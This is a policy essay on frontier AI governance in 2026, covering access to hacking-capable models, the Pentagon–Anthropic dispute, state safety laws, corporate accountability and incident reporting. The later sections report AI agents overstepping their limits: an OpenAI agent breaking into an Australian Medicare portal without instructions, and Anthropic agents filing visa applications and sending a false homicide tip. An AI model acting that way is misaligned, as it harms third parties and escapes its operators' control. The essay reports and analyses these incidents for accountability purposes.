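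Amazon's technique would get a mixed score. On Anthropic's evidence, it added almost nothing to what weaker models could do and unlocked only one kind of task. But it was easy to use, since by Anthropic's description a user essentially asked the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If added capability matters most, as it probably should, the technique was a minor problem that did not justify taking the model away from everyone. Officials who gave more weight to ease of use might disagree, and in June there was no agreed scale to settle the matter.

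A scale written by developers has the same weakness as any standard an industry sets for itself. The government could adopt the four criteria but decide what score would justify an order. The FRONTIER Act would encourage this, because a final order must include a technical assessment that applies the secretary's published methods for judging a danger, if there are any. Yet the bill doesn't require the secretary to publish methods, and a provisional order can go ahead without the assessment. If the secretary had to publish them within, say, six months of the law's passage, developers would know in advance what could get a model suspended, and a judge could review an order against those methods instead of relying on two conflicting accounts of a telephone call.

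## Who gets to use the strongest models, the military included

Developers and officials have to decide who may use a model more often than they have to decide whether to shut it down. They need to settle who may use a dangerous capability, whether the government may use a model in ways its developer rejects, and whether the public gets a fair share of the benefits. A policy can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, if a developer offers its best hacking model only to a hundred trusted companies, most criminals can't use it, but neither can most hospitals.

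### Restricted access: Mythos and Daybreak

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use its Claude Mythos Preview model for defensive cybersecurity. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix those flaws before attackers had a similar model. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic chose these organizations, mainly because they build or maintain software that many other people depend on.

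The government's part was smaller. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon, describes how Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before letting outsiders use Mythos, and later gave government partners access too. According to press reports from around mid-April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. Officials thus had early warning and became users themselves, but Anthropic chose all the other users. Officials did choose for a few days in June, when they let some American organizations return to the newer Mythos 5 before lifting the Fable 5 suspension.

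OpenAI sells a model widely but restricts some of its functions. The public version of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak program, with less restrictive safeguards. Ordinary customers can use the rest of the model, but anyone who gets past the safeguards can also use its dangerous hacking abilities.

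Both companies can choose users quickly and know their models better than any official does, but they also have commercial interests. Amazon and Google, for example, are investors in Anthropic as well as Glasswing partners. They were obvious choices because so much of the world's software runs on their systems. But a smaller company that Anthropic left out had nobody to appeal to.

American law requires a laboratory that wants to work with anthrax to register with a federal agency, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. A similar scheme for AI models that are good at hacking would have public criteria and a way to challenge a refusal. But it might be too slow, because a lead in hacking ability may last only months before rivals catch up, whereas anthrax stays dangerous for decades. A reasonable compromise would let the developer pick the first users but have the government publish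 the criteria and hear appeals within a few weeks.

### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Many business customers reach frontier models through a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that hosts the models on its own computers. The provider can refuse a customer, check who is paying, notice unusual amounts of use and test the models. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security work, through partner platforms since March 2025. Cloud providers and the Pentagon both test each new version before the Pentagon approves it for operations.

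A host can also report what it finds to the government, as Amazon did with Fable 5. Amazon was Anthropic's investor and host and also develops competing models. A company in that position may find flaws that others miss, but it has reasons to exaggerate some and play down others. Officials can't easily tell from a telephone call which it is doing. It would be safer to require hosts to send serious findings in writing to the developer and CAISI at the same time, much as the FRONTIER Act would require of verifiers.

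In January 2024 the Biden administration also proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, but it left office without finishing the rule. Such a rule would reveal who was buying a great deal of computing power, but it would be less useful against misuse of an existing model, because a cloud company may be unable to tell whether requests come from a bank's security team or a thief. The developer can often tell by reading the requests, but Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude, so its limits on military use depended on a contract.

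### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

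That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The blogger thezvi, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, calls the clause "highly unusual language".

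In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each refusal. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can combine records that may each reveal little into a detailed picture of anyone's life, on a huge scale, and Amodei thinks the law does not yet account for this. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, mainly because he considers today's models too unreliable. He accepts that such weapons may eventually be vital to national defense, and says the Pentagon did not accept his offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

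On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of others, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The threats do mostly conflict, because an official who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected company to supply the software, although an army can need software and still distrust its supplier.

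Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo had called Anthropic "hostile", sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

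### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The older statute, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

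Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the case under the older statute. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for public criticism. She also found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable model. The Pentagon could buy from someone else, but the statute did not let Hegseth order all Pentagon contractors to boycott Anthropic.

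Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant because FASCSA was concerned with what the company did to its product.

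The majority relied partly on two past incidents, described in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had refused some tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed its use in an overseas military operation. Lin considered what seem to be the same incidents and saw little cause for concern. The refusals had affected a health agency using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. As for the operation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

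The two courts also differed over how much practical control Anthropic had. Lin treated its restrictions as promises in a contract, while Katsas thought the company could enforce them through training, so that a defense system might "fail to engage" when needed. Each view is partly right. A model already on the Pentagon's computers stays as it is, but the Pentagon will want newer versions, and Anthropic decides how to train those. Testing each new version reduces the risk of a refusal, though a test may miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances.

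The majority's decision is worryingly broad. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the Pentagon could probably use the same reasoning against any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. She thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, although the phrase "any person" gives the majority some support.

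For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. An injunction in the California case still blocks the broader measures (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

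### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Yet the contract permits "all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused.

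The contract's limit on weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could weaken this limit without asking Congress. OpenAI answers that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed. But in the clauses OpenAI published, only the reference to a January 2023 weapons directive clearly specifies which version applies.

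OpenAI relies more on technical safeguards. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs filters and can update them. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI thinks cloud-only access rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. That is probably true where an enemy can jam communications, but a drone with a reliable connection could take instructions from a distant data center.

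| | "Any lawful use" clause | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No limit beyond the law | No mass surveillance | No deliberate surveillance, even with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No limit beyond the law | No lethal autonomous warfare | Human control where law or Pentagon policy requires it; cloud use only |
| Developer's technical control | None | None over a delivered model | Filters that OpenAI runs and updates |

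Three days after reaching this agreement, the Pentagon justified its designation of Anthropic partly by citing a fear that the company might interfere with a model during an operation. But OpenAI's contract gives it more technical ability to interfere than Anthropic had. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or they may have cared mainly about who had the formal right to decide. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

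### The case for leaving lawful uses to the government

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The argument behind that accusation has four steps:

1. Decisions about war and intelligence belong to people who answer to voters.
2. The law sets the limits, and within them elected leaders and the officials they appoint choose what to do.
3. A supplier that prohibits a lawful use takes part of that choice away from them.
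4. Military contracts should therefore permit every lawful use.

Amodei accepts the first step, writing that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The second step is weaker than it looks, because elected representatives have never considered many of the uses that the law permits. Congress has not voted on whether a general-purpose AI model may choose whom to kill, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons come from a directive that the department can rewrite.

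The third step depends on how many suppliers there are. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised these concerns. If that was true, Anthropic's refusal inconvenienced the Pentagon but was hardly a veto. A refusal would come much closer to a veto if it came from a developer far ahead of the rest.

The form of the restriction also matters. Commanders can plan around a fixed prohibition, but an executive who grants exceptions by telephone is judging a particular operation. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, says that Anthropic's two exceptions concern broad areas of use and that it wants no part in operational decisions. But Michael says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If his account is accurate, Anthropic was wrong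 to offer that arrangement.

Even if every step of the argument were sound, it would justify only choosing another supplier, not a boycott by every military contractor. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and the government did not dispute the estimate.

### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Anthropic's argument also has four steps:

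1. A company may normally decline to sell its product for a use it considers wrong or unsafe.
2. A developer knows where its model is likely to fail.
3. The law sometimes permits a harmful use only because legislators wrote it before the technology existed.
4. A narrow refusal, announced in advance, leaves the government free to buy elsewhere.

The first step has a close precedent. In 2016 the drug company Pfizer tightened its distribution to keep its products out of lethal injections, although executions were legal and elected officials had ordered them. Some states turned to other sources of drugs or other methods. Pfizer's refusal made executions harder to carry out but did not determine whether they happened.

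The second step is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer is a technical question, though the Pentagon also tests models and may know more about combat. Anthropic had one technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main objection was that such surveillance is incompatible with democracy. That may well be right, but training a model gives a company no special authority to decide it.

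The third step could be abused. A company can always claim that the law is out of date, and another developer might use the same argument to refuse work on nuclear deterrence. The claim is most convincing when the company can point to a specific gap in the law, as Amodei did with purchased data. The fourth step gets weaker as a developer becomes harder to replace, because its refusal then affects what the country can do.

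### Two lawful but new uses

Suppose the Pentagon buys location and browsing records for every adult in Chicago and asks a model to rank them by how likely they are to be helping a foreign government. Officials could have bought such data years ago, but they would have needed a huge number of analysts to read it all. In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the department had no interest in it, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But government lawyers might not count searching purchased data as mass surveillance.

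Under an "any lawful use" clause, the search could go ahead if those lawyers approved it. Anthropic's terms would forbid it, but the company would have no way of knowing it had happened. OpenAI's original wording barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which might not have included commercial data. On March 2 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. The new wording probably bans the Chicago search, though the Pentagon could argue that it was looking for foreign agents and monitored everyone else only incidentally. OpenAI's filters might at least detect the search.

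Anthropic has the better argument. No elected official has approved this kind of search, the harm could be great and hard to reverse, and a refusal gives Congress time to decide. If Congress then debated and authorized the practice, Anthropic could no longer claim that the law had not caught up. It could still decline to take part, as Pfizer did, but it would be refusing on grounds of conscience.

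The government has a stronger argument for letting a general-purpose model direct a warship's whole defense when so many drones attack at once that the crew cannot choose targets quickly enough. The Navy can test how often the model makes mistakes, its own sailors face much of the risk, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could sink the ship. The Navy has had automatic defensive guns since the 1980s, but giving a general-purpose model this much control would be new. A developer's warning about reliability should carry a lot of weight at first, but much less if the Navy's tests show that the model does better than the crew.

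A sensible rule would let a supplier openly refuse a use before signing a contract, but never let it interrupt an operation already under way. The government could buy from another supplier, but it could not punish the one that refused. If the country depended on one developer, Congress might have to require that company to supply the military, and Congress should then vote on the disputed uses itself.

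### A fair share for everyone else

Even if the right organizations get a hacking model and the military gets fair terms, most people could still miss out on the benefits of frontier AI. Governments could respond by providing public computing power, guaranteeing allies access or requiring developers to serve all customers on equal terms.

Public computing programs already exist on a small scale. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and some credits for commercial models. Britain has built a public supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, with about 5,400 advanced chips. These programs let universities study open models, train smaller ones and do safety research that companies might neglect. But the largest private clusters have hundreds of thousands of chips, so the public programs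 are too small to train a rival frontier model. They also give researchers no right to use models that developers restrict, such as Mythos.

Allied governments have a different problem, because an American official can cut off their access overnight. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered British users as well as Chinese ones, and American organizations got access back first. Yet British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones and have the same flaws to repair. An agreement could guarantee allies' cybersecurity agencies access at the same time as American agencies. It would have to bind the US government as well as the developer, and giving more people access would make leaks more likely. Foreign citizens would benefit only if their governments used the access well.

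A duty to serve everyone on equal terms would have the largest effect on developers. American law has long treated railroads and telephone companies as common carriers, which must accept any reasonable request for service and may not discriminate unfairly between customers. A similar duty would stop a developer from cutting off a customer for competitive reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic abruptly ended most of the direct access to Claude that it gave Windsurf, a coding company, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The duty would not lower prices for everyone or add computing power, so people who could not afford the best models would still need subsidies.

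Equal service could also conflict with safety. American railroads have to carry chlorine, although a serious leak could bankrupt them. A developer under the same duty might have to sell its hacking model to anyone who could pay. The law would therefore need an exception for dangerous functions, and officials would have to stop companies from using that exception to exclude their rivals. A duty to serve every customer for every lawful purpose would give the Pentagon what it demanded from Anthropic. Congress could avoid this by applying the duty to prices and the choice of customers, and letting developers prohibit particular uses if they prohibited them for everyone. Anthropic could then forbid the military to use its models for mass surveillance, but only if it also forbade police forces and private companies to do so.

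## Holding a private developer to account

Rules for developers, including a duty to treat customers equally, achieve little unless somebody can question a company that breaks them and act if its answer is unsatisfactory. Bovens's test has four parts: an identifiable actor, a forum, an explanation that the forum can question, and possible consequences. When a frontier model does harm, the actor is usually easy to identify, but most present arrangements are weaker on the other three parts.

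### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's law. In both states, the main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

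| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer must publish one and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
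| Who can sue for the fine | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for some safety staff | General labor law |

A company that publishes a framework has no obvious forum to answer to, because anyone can read the framework but no reader can make the company discuss it. California's attorney general partly fills this gap, with the power to sue a developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But the attorney general can enforce only what the company promised, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The fines are also small. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on searching its records for misbehavior by its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so California's maximum fine for one violation would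 pay for less than two days of that search.

Incident reports have a definite forum and a deadline, but the duty covers very few incidents. SB 53 recognizes four kinds:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

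Anthropic's 20 visa applications hurt nobody, so the company probably had no duty to report them to California. Because New York largely copied California's definition of a reportable incident, its shorter deadline would have made no difference. California also keeps the reports confidential and publishes only an anonymized summary each year, so voters can't tell which company was involved in an incident.

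Whistleblowers can tell the attorney general what a company has left out. SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal or other penalty, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

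These rules don't protect contractors or engineers on other teams, who may be the first to notice an agent misbehaving. New York's general labor law is broader, because it also protects contractors and former employees. Former employees need this protection. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticized it. OpenAI dropped the terms only after journalists published them.

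### Boards, trusts and foundations

A company's managers answer to its board, and the board answers to shareholders, who mostly care about money. Anthropic and OpenAI have each given some power to people who are supposed to consider the public interest as well.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company but hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, and over time a majority. A director who ignored a serious danger could lose their seat. But the trustees choose their own successors and answer to no outside body, and a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent.

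Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and they must own at least 2 percent of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A hospital hacked by a Claude agent could sue for its losses but could not challenge the board's decision to take the risk.

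OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26 percent of the company when the present structure took effect in October 2025. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can order the company to halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, made such powers a condition of accepting the structure. On safety questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to account from outside because they can ask for information and go to court. The Foundation's board is a much weaker check. When the structure took effect, all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves.

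A board can have the legal authority to fire a company's leader and still be unable to make the decision last. OpenAI's previous board fired Sam Altman in 2023, accusing him of not being "consistently candid" but giving few details. He returned after most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft.

Stix and colleagues propose something closer to daily supervision of the models a company uses internally. One team would monitor the systems, and a separate oversight board would decide which of them the company may use internally, and how. The company would also describe each system's abilities and safeguards to selected government agencies before internal use began. This disclosure matters most for accountability, because without it the company would still be both the actor giving an account of its conduct and the forum judging it.

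A developer that sells shares to the public must also tell investors about material risks, and investors can sue over false statements. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October and, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, listed its shares on November 19. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, want large private developers to disclose as much as listed ones. They describe OpenAI's and Anthropic's unusual legal structures as "accountability shields" that sound civic-minded. They also dismiss runaway AI as a subject for corporate filings. That dismissal looks less convincing after this year's incidents, but their case for disclosure does not depend on it.

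Securities law protects investors rather than third parties. A listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, but the rule applies to breaches of the company's own systems. If its AI agent broke into someone else's systems, the company would have to disclose this only if the consequences for investors were serious enough.

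### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on September 29 promised outside auditing on top of these internal arrangements. The signatories were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the operative text, which has four "layers of controls and audits":

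1. Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
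4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. The companies had already taken or promised some of the measures.

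On December 3 the companies met the administration's task force and agreed on dates, as Reuters reported:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

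The dates are for hiring an auditor and holding a meeting, not for finishing an audit or publishing a report. The auditor and the internal team explain their findings to the board committee, which can order changes, but the committee does not have to explain itself to anyone outside the company. By Bovens's test, the Accord creates some accountability within each company. The Super Intelligence Force may become an outside forum, since it called the December meeting, but the Accord gives it no right to see the auditors' reports and sets no penalty for a company that fails.

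The Accord might be enforceable through other laws. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warns that a signatory that breaks its word could face a suit for deceptive practices. If the signatory is a listed company, the Securities and Exchange Commission could also act over a material misrepresentation. The signatories pledged to carry out the measures whether or not the law required them, which would help a plaintiff. It would still be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", but easy to prove that it had hired no auditor by December 31. The December dates therefore made the Accord a little more enforceable than it was when the companies signed it.

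Voluntary promises may also not outlast the president who asked for them. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the safety commitments they had made to President Biden (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A company that didn't comment may still have continued its safety work, but nobody could require it to answer.

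### Whether incident notification was really compulsory

Less than two weeks after the signing, the Super Intelligence Force took a much harder line. After Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications and, as VandeHei and Allen reported, a false homicide tip that its AI had sent to the Philadelphia police, the Force declared incident notification "not optional". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", though the Force named no penalty. According to the Polish broadcaster RMF24, in *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Force called notification a national security duty and expected companies to cooperate with federal and state police.

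The demand had almost no legal force. A White House task force can coordinate federal agencies, but it needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company, just as President Truman needed one to seize the steel mills. The task force identified no such statute, and it issued a statement rather than a regulation.

The administration's next steps fit this reading. Within days the Force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On October 16 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. The next day, according to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the visa case as a reason the Force was considering mandatory reporting. Officials would hardly have needed to consider it if reporting were already mandatory.

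President Biden's reporting rules, by contrast, rested on a statute, the Defense Production Act. According to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024), the Commerce Department began applying the rules in January 2024 but would not say which companies had to comply, so the public could not check whether they did. Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026). The statute made the reporting duty enforceable, but because Biden had created it by executive order, his successor could cancel it the same way.

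The October demand may still have changed companies' behavior, because they had watched the government take Fable 5 off the market in June and several of them sell to federal agencies. According to National Law Review, the Justice Department's new task force will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on judging companies' compliance measures. Prosecutors may therefore treat a company that reported promptly more leniently. A company that chooses to report must tell the truth, because knowingly making a materially false statement to federal officials is a crime.

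Officials may even offer companies leniency in exchange for information. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes the Force urging agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, though this is a weak source because it is a software vendor's news page. There is a precedent in aviation, where American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can often avoid a penalty. Such leniency is sensible for near misses, but it would be a bad policy if it also protected a company from claims by people the incident had harmed.

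One clear advantage of the voluntary federal practices of October 16 is that they cover many incidents the compulsory state laws miss. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that they define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises the limits its operator has set, and that they also cover near misses. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. Federal officials would also need the expertise to judge what companies told them. CAISI, which the administration has renamed CAISSI, has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

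### Legislative inquiries and the Medicare breach

A legislature can question a company in public, which few regulators do. A committee of the US Congress can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and defying a subpoena or lying to the committee can lead to prosecution. The committee cannot fine a company for what it learns, so the consequences have to come from voters, customers, courts or a new law. In 1994 seven tobacco executives told a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. None of them went to prison for it, but the hearing and the documents released around that time helped turn opinion against the companies, which in 1998 agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion.

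Australia's inquiry into OpenAI is the most complete case so far of a legislature questioning a frontier developer about what its agents did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent without the safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program, Medicare. Documents released to parliament on November 23 fill in most of what followed, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

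- June 19, Australian time: the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- August 12: by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs.
- September 10: OpenAI emails an address at Services Australia meant for tips from the public.
- September 11: staff notice the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
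- September 15: they confirm the vulnerability.
- September 19: nine days after the email, word has reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI therefore waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. This broke no reporting rule, because Australia had none for this kind of incident. In late 2025 the government had dropped a plan for mandatory guardrails and set up a safety institute without statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), an AI evaluation expert said the country had "no federal oversight of AI models".

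In Bovens's terms, the actor was OpenAI. The agent had acted without instructions, but software cannot be held to account. OpenAI had built the agent, run it without the usual safeguards and failed to notice the breach for weeks. It is much less clear who inside OpenAI decided to wait. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who spoke of what "we" had wanted, so the many hands behind the decision stayed anonymous.

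A parliamentary committee on AI held its hearing in Sydney on October 6. Altman declined to appear, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported, and the committee had no practical way to compel a witness in California. OpenAI sent a senior executive, which was better than sending a lawyer's letter, but the company still chose who would answer for it.

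The explanation was fairly good. Kwon apologized and said that OpenAI had held back because it wanted to understand more first. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would report future breaches immediately, monitor more closely during training, and review tests going back to November 2025. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written to it, which meant the committee was relying on OpenAI for much of its evidence of what the company had done wrong.

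The consequences for the company were mild. The Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI paid no fine, but it suffered embarrassment and some diplomatic trouble, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach with Altman himself. On the facts published so far, a heavy penalty would have been hard to justify. The breach was a less serious fault than the delay, because OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records and Albanese called the direct implications minor.

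The inquiry's larger result was a plan for new laws. On November 10 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it has not published the full review, citing national security. It plans legislation in 2027 to create a regulator that could penalize companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome compulsory reporting and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

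The American rules would have helped little in this case. SB 53 would probably not have required a report because, as far as anyone has shown, nobody was hurt and the agent deceived nobody at OpenAI. The breach almost certainly meets the federal definition of a control incident, but the document containing that definition is not legally binding on companies.

Australia's review also suggested a new crime of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit it if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. This suits cases involving AI agents, because existing hacking laws usually require a person who meant to break in. Australia has had a similar offense for foreign bribery since 2024.

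### Negligence and strict liability

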